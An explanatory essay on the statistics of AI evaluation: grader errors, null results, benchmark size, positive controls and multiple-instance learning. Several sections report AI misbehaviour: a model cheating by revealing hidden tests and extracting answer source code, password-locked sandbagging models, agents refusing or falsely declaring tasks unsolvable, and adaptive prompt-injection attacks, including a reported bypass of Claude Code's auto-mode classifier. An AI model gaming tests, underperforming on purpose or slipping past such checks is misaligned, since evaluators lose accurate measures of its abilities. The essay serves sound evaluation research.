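Having a model grade the same answer repeatedly is a limited way to catch mistakes, because the model tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on answers that people had already marked. Each model rated each answer ten times under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and after separating the right answers from the wrong ones, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore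 carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model, unlimited ratings would carry only as much information as just under two independent ones. Larger models were not clearly better.

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and a tester counts a response as a success only if the grader passes it twice. If the two ratings were independent, both would be wrong for 0.01% of failures, and an impossible task would look solved in 1% of 100-attempt tests. If the ratings of failed responses have a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong for about 0.7% of failures, and the task looks solved in 51% of tests, compared with 63% when each response is rated once.

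A majority vote also becomes less accurate when ratings are correlated. In the study's simulations, the majority of ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time when the ratings were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, it was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a single rating.

Agreement between ratings can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. Some statistical models estimate a grader's error rates from its repeated ratings, without human marks. The standard version treats ratings as independent, so it counts consistent mistakes as correct. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, and none of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value based on human marks. Allowing for correlation between ratings helped a lot when the grader was good, but not when it was close to guessing.

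For graders that did better than chance, having humans mark a tenth of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. The human marks didn't help the grading model decide which individual answers were correct. This matters most when an any-of-k score depends on one or two marked successes.

### Cheating as a grading error

A grading program can work exactly as written and still pass an attempt that shouldn't count. For example, if a model finds the expected answer in a hidden file, its answer is correct, but the attempt is a false positive because it doesn't show the ability the test was meant to measure.

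METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software.

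METR estimated Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a long horizon. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

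The same choice arises for a time horizon, although it is not an any-of-k score. Suppose a model cheats on 60% of its attempts at a task and succeeds on 10% of the rest.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate | Any-of-10 | Any-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| Left out and replaced with honest attempts | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| As success | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

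Someone who starts the model ten times and needs an honest solution has a 34% chance of getting one, so counting cheating as failure gives the right answer for that person. The 65% is closer to what the model could do if it couldn't cheat, but that figure assumes that the cheating attempts would have gone as well as the honest ones, and a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. The 64% success rate measures how often the model gets past the grader, which could be the right quantity if the tester wants to know whether a model can get around restrictions.

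With enough attempts, honest successes make up for the cheating that the tester counts as failure, unless the model cheats every time. Undetected cheating is worse, because it adds up over many attempts like any other false positive. Testers can record cheating as a separate result, so that readers can count it as a success or a failure. They should also record the instructions, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

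### What the remedies cost

Suppose a tester runs 50 attempts at each of 100 tasks and grades them with the grader from the earlier example, and the true success rate is 2.2% on every task. The true any-of-50 score is 68%. The table also shows how often an impossible task would look solved under each rule.

| Rule | Responses to read | Any-of-50 score (true value 68%) | Impossible task "solved" |
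|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the grader's marks | 0 | 78% | 39% |
| Confirm every marked success by hand | about 150 | 64% | 0% |
| Use a stricter grader (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.999) | 0 | 52% | 5% |
| Require two marked successes | 0 | 44% | 9% |

Reviewing every response marked as a success is usually the best use of effort, because successes are rare. Here that means reading 150 of 5,000 responses, or fewer if the reviewer stops at the first confirmed success on each task. Review takes much more work when half of all attempts succeed, or when each record covers a day of an agent's activity and only a specialist can judge it.

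Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people read the same 80 conversations without seeing the automatic grades. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. A second reader is worthwhile when a claim depends on a single success.

**Sampling marked failures** is the only one of these remedies that can reveal missed successes, but random sampling is slow when misses are rare. The 4,850 marked failures in the example contain about 11 real successes, and a random sample of 400 has a 40% chance of containing none. For an any-of-k score, reading attempts at tasks without a confirmed success is more efficient, because a missed success on any other task can't change the score. The example would have about 36 such tasks, and reading all 1,800 attempts at them would add about 4 tasks to the score.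 Small random samples are much better at finding a systematic fault. Reading a few of the 100 ordering conversations that passed would probably have shown that something was wrong.

**A stricter grader**, such as one that runs more tests on a programming task, doesn't require anyone to read the attempts, but someone has to build it and measure its error rates again. The grader in the table removes most false positives but misses four in ten real successes, so it understates the score at 50 attempts. With hundreds of attempts, the understatement shrinks and removing false positives matters more.

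**Requiring two marked successes** needs no human work or new software, but it can miss a rare ability. The 9% in the table assumes that false positives are independent. If the model often gives a particular kind of wrong answer that fools the grader, the second marked success is likely to be the same mistake.

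## What can be concluded when every attempt fails?

A *null result* is a test in which the grader marks no attempt as a success. The observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher, because a behavior that occurs once in a thousand attempts will usually not show up in a hundred. How much higher it could be depends on the number of attempts and on whether a shared cause could have made them all fail.

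### How high could the true rate be?

The usual upper bound on the success rate *p* is the value at which *n* independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time. At any higher rate, that many failures in a row would be rarer still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 25.9% after ten attempts and 2.95% after 100. The formula is a one-sided version of the exact interval used when some attempts succeed. It puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end because the lower end is already zero. The two-sided version gives upper limits of 31% and 3.6%.

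A simpler version, the *rule of three*, comes from taking logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They advise using it for more than 30 cases; with fewer, the bound is somewhat too high.

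If all *n* attempts fail, the chance that someone who can make *k* attempts at the same task succeeds at least once could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n). This comes from putting the exact bound into the any-of-k formula.

| Failures in a row | Exact bound on the success rate | 3/n | Bound on any-of-10 | Bound on any-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 26% | over 99.9% |
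| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |

If the attacker can make as many attempts as the tester did, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is always 95%. To get that bound below 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. For an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, the tester would need more than 58,000 failures in a row on a single request.

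Seeing every attempt fail can easily mislead a tester when an attacker will make many more attempts than the tester did. If the true success rate is 0.1%, 100 attempts will all fail 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose a developer can afford to fix only one of two equally harmful problems. The first occurred in 15% of thousands of test attempts, and the second in none of ten. If the developer treats the 26% bound as the second problem's rate, the money will go to a problem that may not exist. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such caution can lead to worse decisions later.

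Some analysts prefer a Bayesian estimate with a prior based on what is already known, such as results from similar cases. Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 100 failures, the average success rate is 0.98% under the uniform prior and 0.50% under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice.

### How much evidence does a null result carry?

In July 2026, Kaur proposed measuring a null result by how far it should change someone's mind. The method compares two possible rates of harmful answers, *p* and half of *p*. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of the result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower one. For *n* independent attempts with no harmful answer, it is

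[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them gets a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 1% against 0.5% is 0.073, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 7% chance. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

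The table gives the number of attempts needed, all without a harmful answer, to meet four standards.

| Standard | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on the higher rate fall to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

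The right standard of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds must then fall to 1 to 100 before release. Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as a practical limit. If all of them fail, the odds don't even halve for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000.

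The first three rows also depend on setting the lower rate at half the higher one. If the comparison is instead with a model that never gives a harmful answer, about half as many attempts are enough. For example, 230 attempts instead of 458 would reduce the odds on a 1% rate to a tenth of their initial value.

A less intuitive result from Kaur is that when harm is common, a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a test with one. The next table shows how much each test outcome changes the odds after 520 attempts.

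| Rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.2 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.9 times toward the higher rate |

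In the first row, even a single harmful answer favors the lower rate, because we would expect about five at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A clean test and a single harmful answer support opposite conclusions only for rates below about 0.27%. The clean test is stronger evidence for rates down to 0.13%, and the single harmful answer is stronger below that.

These comparisons are about how often a model does something, not whether it can. One confirmed success is enough to show that it can.

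### Do safety benchmarks prove anything?

Kaur accepts many criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects some critics' conclusion that they are nearly worthless. Kaur points to medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, led regulators to require larger and better-planned trials instead of giving up on trials. The eight public test sets in Kaur's review have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 needed for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. This comparison is only about size, because the sets don't all measure harmful answers. One, for instance, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

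Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

This answers the objection that the tests are too small to show anything. A harder objection is that the test prompts may not resemble what people will send. Kaur agrees that a null result puts no limit on harm from other prompts unless the tester can justify a link between those prompts and the ones tested. All the harm could come from a kind of request that the test leaves out.

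Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Nobody seems to have published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

The calculations also assume that the scoring rule stays the same and that attempts are independent. Attempts that use prompts written from one template may not be independent. If a model recognizes the test and behaves differently throughout, thousands of failed attempts may all result from that recognition.

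### What more attempts can't repair

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The guide applies the rule of three only to the number of patients. Similarly, when every attempt by an AI model fails, a tester needs to know whether a success could have occurred and whether anyone would have noticed it.

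Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to succeed on 10% of attempts at a task or to be unable to do it at all. There is also a 10% chance that a fault in the test makes every attempt fail. After 10 failures, the chance that the model can do the task falls from 50% to 29%. After 100 failures it is 9%, and it stays there even after a million, because a capable model would also fail every time if the test had the fault. If a fault were impossible, 100 failures would bring the chance down to 0.003%. After 100 failures, reducing the chance of a fault to 1% would lower the chance that the model can do the task to about 1%, while another thousand failed attempts would barely change it.

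**Broken or unsuitable set-ups** are common enough to worry about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organizations. Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. Conflicting instructions from the test and the agent software also lowered scores. In the team's own study of airline customer-service tasks, errors and ambiguities made the all-of-5 measure understate leading agents' performance by nearly half.

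Refusals can look like inability if a tester reads only the final scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) described a check of 6,390 attempts, ten by each of nine models at each of 71 hacking challenges. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did not engage with the challenge. It kept sending refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve those challenges. In a test of safeguards, the tester would have been looking for these refusals.

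Other models tried for a while and then gave up. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that several agents said something like "the task can't be solved" in about 30% of their messages on difficult tasks. Different instructions might have kept them going, but repeating the same instructions probably wouldn't.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know which models these were, had 160 person-hours to find them. It classified only one of five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others.

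The second team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, which neither changing the prompt nor training on other kinds of tasks had done reliably. It also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The team still classified only two of five models correctly. For a capability test, recovering the ability may be enough, because the tester doesn't need to know why the model had hidden it.

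A weak defense can look perfect if the test leaves out the attacks that would beat it. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared a fixed set of prompt-injection attacks with attacks adapted to each defense. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. With the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 4.6% of the adapted ones did.

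*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found even larger differences. It tested 12 defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who worked hard to adapt to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. More attempts with the original attacks would have kept failing and made the bound look better.

A large number of testers doesn't guarantee that someone will find the right attack, either. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret by email, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for people like these is below 0.05% per attempt. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, found the result encouraging but noted that it doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. Google suspended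 an account during the challenge because too many emails were arriving, so it is worth checking that every attempt reached the model.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a case in which the test should find something. In a capability evaluation, the tester runs a model known to have the ability through the same procedure as the model under test. If the control also fails every time, the tested model's failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If the control succeeds on all ten attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate in this set-up is at least 74% (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74).

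Kaur argues that a null result can't be weighed without knowing how often the procedure detects unsafe models, and that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never publish this rate. A high detection rate isn't enough to make a null result informative, because the tester also needs to know how often the procedure would mark an acceptable model as dangerous. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, counted as a single trial, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure reduces the odds only to two-thirds of their previous value.

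Models with a password can serve as controls for sandbagging. The tester uses the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then checks whether the procedure brings it out without the password. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, prompting did not bring the ability out, but training on one correct answer did. They caution that these models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Kaur notes that the control also makes the test look more sensitive than it is if only the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

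The natural control for a defense is to run the same attacks with the defense switched off. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense. With almost any defense, including one that did nothing, the success rate of those attacks on that model would have been close to zero.

### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so users don't have to approve each step. Before making this mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from the company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen beforehand, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude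 Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

For each model, 720 independent failures would put the average success rate of such attacks below 0.42%. If each scenario either always works or never does, there are only 72 independent results, so the bound rises to 4.1%. For any one scenario, ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

The test had a partial positive control. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with automatic review, and 19.03% of the time with full access, so the scenarios and grading could produce successes. But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the newer Claude models without auto mode. At that rate, a set of 720 attempts would have no successes about half the time, even without auto mode. Zero successes is therefore decent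 evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode made them safer.

Some people at Anthropic had already expressed great confidence. One said in a public discussion in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". When the results came out, Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that an attack designed for this target worked in 60% to 80% of runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts for different versions of the attack as 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5, and adds that Rehberger calls the samples small. For 3 successes in 5 runs, the exact 95% interval is 15% to 95%, and even the lower end is far above the bound from the commissioned test.

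The two results don't contradict each other, because the bound covers only attacks like the 72 in the test. In an update, Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, so it may have belonged to a class that the test wasn't meant to sample. The classification makes little difference to a user whose computer runs an attacker's program. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

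Anthropic's announcement also reported that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers and, after improvements, missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Both results show that the classifier can miss harmful actions, though neither measures how often it does so in ordinary use. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

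## How do sampled attempts differ from bags in multiple-instance learning?

The any-of-*k* score counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. *Multiple-instance learning*, a branch of machine learning, has used the same rule since the 1990s. Its training examples, called *instances*, come in groups called *bags*. Each bag has a single label, but its instances have no visible labels. A task closely resembles a bag whose instances are the attempts, and much of the arithmetic is the same. But a multiple-instance learner is given the bag's label and has to work out which instances explain it, whereas an evaluator uses the attempts to work out what the model can do.

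### Keys, molecules and musk

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduces the problem with a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Each employee hands over a key chain with one key that fits, but the locksmith can't try the keys in the door, so the only way to find the right shape is to compare the chains.

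Their real subject was drug design. Most drugs work by fitting into a site on a much larger molecule. A drug molecule keeps changing shape as its bonds rotate, and only one or a few of its shapes fit. Chemists can observe whether the molecule works but not which shape made it work, so the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances.

Dietterich and colleagues tested their methods on molecules that people had judged to smell of musk or not. They described each shape a molecule could take by 166 measurements. Their best algorithm looked for a range of values on each important measurement, so that every musk had at least one shape within all the ranges and no other molecule had any. It classified 89% of molecules correctly. Algorithms that treated every shape of a musk as one that fits did much worse.

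If a positive instance counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, the rule is

bag label = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Under the *standard assumption* in multiple-instance learning, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Foulds and Frank point out in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that this rule is asymmetric. If "harmful" is the positive label, one harmful answer makes the whole request harmful, which is the attacker's any-of-*k* rule. A tester who made "refused" the positive label would count a request as safe if the model refused even once.

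### Rules other than "at least one"

Some bags are positive only if they contain instances of more than one kind. For example, a photo of a beach must contain both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone the open sea. Foulds and Frank call this the *presence-based* assumption. OpenAI's July scoring of ExploitBench was loosely similar, because different attempts could contribute different milestones.

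Under the *threshold-based* assumption, a bag needs at least *t* positive instances. The *count-based* assumption adds an upper limit *z*:

t ≤ y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ z

With *t* equal to 1 and no upper limit, this is the standard assumption again.

Under the *collective* assumption, a bag's probability of carrying the positive label is the average of its instances' probabilities, so every instance has equal influence. Foulds and Frank explain that this treats a bag as a sample from a larger population specific to that bag, which is also a good description of repeated attempts at one task.

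| Assumption | When the bag is positive | Matching rule for attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least one instance is positive | Any-of-*k* |
| Threshold-based | At least *t* instances are positive | At least *m* of *k* |
| Count-based | Between *t* and *z* instances are positive | Keep tasks the model solves sometimes but not always |
| Collective | With a probability equal to the instances' average | Mean |

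Authors use the terms differently. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, use "collective" for any rule in which more than one instance matters, including threshold rules. Their example is a traffic jam, which requires many cars.

The collective assumption fits how attempts are generated, but it doesn't justify using the mean as the score when an attacker needs only one success.

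### What is given and what is hidden

| | Molecule and its shapes | Task and its attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the bag | Listed in advance | Drawn at random |
| Label of each member | Hidden | Marked by a grader, with some errors |
| Label of the whole | Known from experiment | Hidden |

Dietterich and colleagues assume that the learner has the complete, finite list of a molecule's shapes. If none of them fits, the molecule is inactive by definition. The same reasoning fails for sampled attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% fails all of 20 independent attempts 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so 20 failures don't show that it is unable to do the task.

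Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, point out that a molecule moves continuously through infinitely many shapes and spends more time in some than in others. They propose treating a bag as a probability distribution from which the learner sees only a sample. The shapes in the musk data came from a random computer search, and for one of the two data sets Dietterich and colleagues kept only a varied selection of the results. The shape that fits the receptor could therefore be missing from a musk's bag. The label would still be right, because people had smelled the substance. An evaluator of an AI model usually has no comparable independent test and has to infer the label from the sampled attempts.

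In Doran and Ray's framework, a bag is negative only if the probability of drawing a positive instance is zero. The label is a property of the distribution, so it doesn't change with the draw. Under the same rule, an evaluation task would be positive whenever its per-attempt success rate is above zero. With a perfect grader, a test could then miss a positive task but never mark a negative one as positive.

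Because language models give almost every text some tiny probability, this definition would make nearly every task positive. To learn bag labels, Doran and Ray must also assume that every positive bag has at least some minimum share of positive instances. In a positive task, 59 independent attempts would find a success at least 95% of the time if that minimum were 5%. But this assumption needs justification, and the power-law curves in jailbreak records suggest that often no such minimum exists. An evaluator can instead choose a minimum that matters in practice, such as one success in 1,000 attempts, and accept that the test will reveal little about rarer behavior.

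### Larger bags and wrong labels

The smaller musk data set had 92 molecules with 476 shapes, about 5 each. The larger had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, about 65 each, and was harder for learning algorithms. Extra shapes don't change whether a molecule smells of musk, but they give the algorithm more irrelevant shapes to rule out.

Extra attempts have a different effect because they change the label the tester calculates. The table shows how often a task would count as positive under two rules, assuming attempts and grading errors are independent.

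| Task and rule | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% success rate, at least one success | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 5% success rate, at least three | 0.1% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Impossible, 1% false positives, at least one | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| Impossible, 1% false positives, at least three | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% |

The first two rows are for a perfect grader. In the third, one wrong instance label can make a bag with no real successes positive, which happens in 18% of 20-attempt runs on an impossible task. Requiring three successes nearly eliminates these false positives at 20 attempts, but it also hides most of the real ability.

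Carbonneau and colleagues give a more extreme case. A classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag labels 99% of negative instances correctly but gets every negative bag wrong, because each bag contains at least one mistake. If the mistakes were independent, some bags would have none. Mistakes in positive bags often do no harm, since one correctly marked success is enough to label the bag correctly. A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them, but in multiple-instance learning the true instance labels needed to measure those rates are often missing.

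### Combining probabilities: max and noisy-OR

Many classifiers give each instance a probability instead of a yes or no. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, compare two ways of combining these into a probability for the bag. The *max* rule takes the largest:

y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

The *noisy-OR* rule calculates the chance that at least one instance is positive, assuming independence:

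y = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) … (1 − yₙ)

The two rules give the same result when every instance has a label of exactly 0 or 1. Noisy-OR becomes the any-of-*k* formula if all instances have the same probability *p*.

Suppose a grader gives each of 20 responses a 2% chance of being harmful. The max rule gives 2% for the whole set, and noisy-OR gives 33%. If the responses differ and the grader's doubts about them are unrelated, noisy-OR is right. If all 20 responses contain the same advice and the grader is unsure whether that advice is harmful, either all of them are harmful or none are, so the max rule is right. For ten unrelated responses that each have a 50% chance of being harmful, the max rule gives 50%, but the chance that at least one is harmful is 99.9%.

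Wang and colleagues tested both rules on speech recognition. They trained networks to locate speech sounds in recordings, using labels that listed which sounds occurred but not when. The instances were short slices of audio, called frames. The error rate on test recordings was 40.7% with max and 91.5% with noisy-OR, compared with 14.9% for a system whose training labels also gave the order of the sounds.

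Part of the trouble was that neighboring frames are correlated. They sound alike, so one false alarm usually covers several of them, and noisy-OR penalizes each as a separate mistake. In one recording, the max system wrongly detected a sound across seven frames, for a training penalty of about 15.5. Under noisy-OR, the penalty would have been at least 48. The noisy-OR system learned to keep all its probabilities low.

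In a large bag, many low probabilities can combine into a high one. The noisy-OR system gave one sound a probability of about 2% in each of 130 frames, which combined to 93% for the whole recording. The recording did contain the sound, so this prediction was already nearly right, and training would do little to raise the probability in the right frames. Wang and colleagues also tested the two rules on street noises such as train horns. The rules were about equally good at deciding whether a recording contained a sound, but noisy-OR was much worse at finding where it occurred.

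Separate attempts are usually less correlated than frames of audio, so noisy-OR can work well for them. If 130 responses each had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 93%. But a grader that never goes below 2% would also give 93% for 130 plainly harmless responses. The grader's low probabilities therefore have to be accurate before noisy-OR is used to combine so many of them.

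### When the match is exact

Suppose a company wants to train a filter that recognizes harmful responses. It collects five responses to each of many requests, and its reviewers record only whether any of the five was harmful. Here the responses are given, they determine the request's label, and nobody has recorded which were harmful. Apart from reviewers' mistakes, this is standard multiple-instance learning.

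A simple approach is to pick one response to each request and give it the request's label. The only possible error is labeling a harmless response "harmful", because a request gets that label if any of its responses is harmful. If each request has five responses, each with an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a harmless response gets the wrong label whenever at least one of the other four is harmful, which happens 19% of the time. With 20 responses per request, it happens 62% of the time.

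In *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, Blum and Kalai (1998) reduce learning from bags to learning from single instances with random mistakes of this one-sided kind. Any type of rule that an algorithm can learn efficiently despite such mistakes can therefore also be learned from bags. For example, they give an efficient method for learning the ranges used in the musk study.

Their result requires all the instances in all the bags to come from a single distribution, as Sabato and Tishby (2011) explain in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*. Independent attempts at each chatbot request don't meet this condition, because some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. If a request produces harm 20% of the time, a harmless response in a set of five attempts gets the wrong label 59% of the time. A harmless response to a request that never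 produces harm always gets the right label. A filter trained on these labels could learn to recognize the subject of the riskier request instead of the harm.

Doran and Ray allow each bag its own distribution, but they require that every kind of negative instance sometimes appear in negative bags. Their example is a learner that has to recognize spoons from labeled photos. If every photo with a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, the learner can't tell from the labels which object is the spoon. A chatbot might likewise add a particular disclaimer only when answering requests that also produced a harmful response. The filter then couldn't tell the disclaimer from the harm.

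Sabato and Tishby allow the instances in a bag to depend on each other in any way. They prove that the number of labeled bags a learner needs to predict the labels of new bags grows only logarithmically with bag size, so bags of 1,000 require far fewer than a hundred times as many labeled bags as bags of 10. Finding a good rule in a reasonable time can still be hard. For the ranges used in the musk study, they cite a proof that, under such dependence, there is probably no method that is efficient in both bag size and the number of measurements.

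Even with unlimited bags, a learner may not be able to tell which instances are positive. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, all the labels are positive and the learner can't distinguish the two kinds. Sampling more attempts per request makes more of the labels positive. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, about 99% of requests with 100 responses are labeled harmful, while about 14 responses per request would split the labels roughly evenly. A number of attempts that is good for finding rare failures can therefore produce poor training labels.

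The company would learn more if its reviewers recorded the share of harmful responses, since a yes-or-no label is the same whether one response in five is harmful or all five are. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) gives efficient methods for predicting bag labels when the instances in a bag come from different distributions, provided the underlying rule has a suitable form. When the label is an average, the methods' guarantees don't depend on the size of the bag.

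With only yes-or-no labels, the company can still try to work out each response's label in stages. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains a classifier on the bags, uses it to relabel the instances in positive bags, and then trains an ordinary classifier on all the instances. Instances in negative bags need no relabeling because they are all negative under the standard assumption.

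If the company also wants to predict which requests are dangerous before the model answers them, it should use the same number of responses for every request or include the number as an input to the predictor. Otherwise, a request with a 5% rate would be labeled "harmful" 23% of the time after 5 responses and 99% of the time after 100, and the predictor could learn to identify which requests reviewers had examined most.

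### Whole runs, steps and tokens

Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish instances that are different versions of one thing, like the shapes of a molecule, from instances that are parts of one thing, like regions of a photo. Repeated attempts are versions, but most of the recent work on language models treats parts of a single response as the instances.

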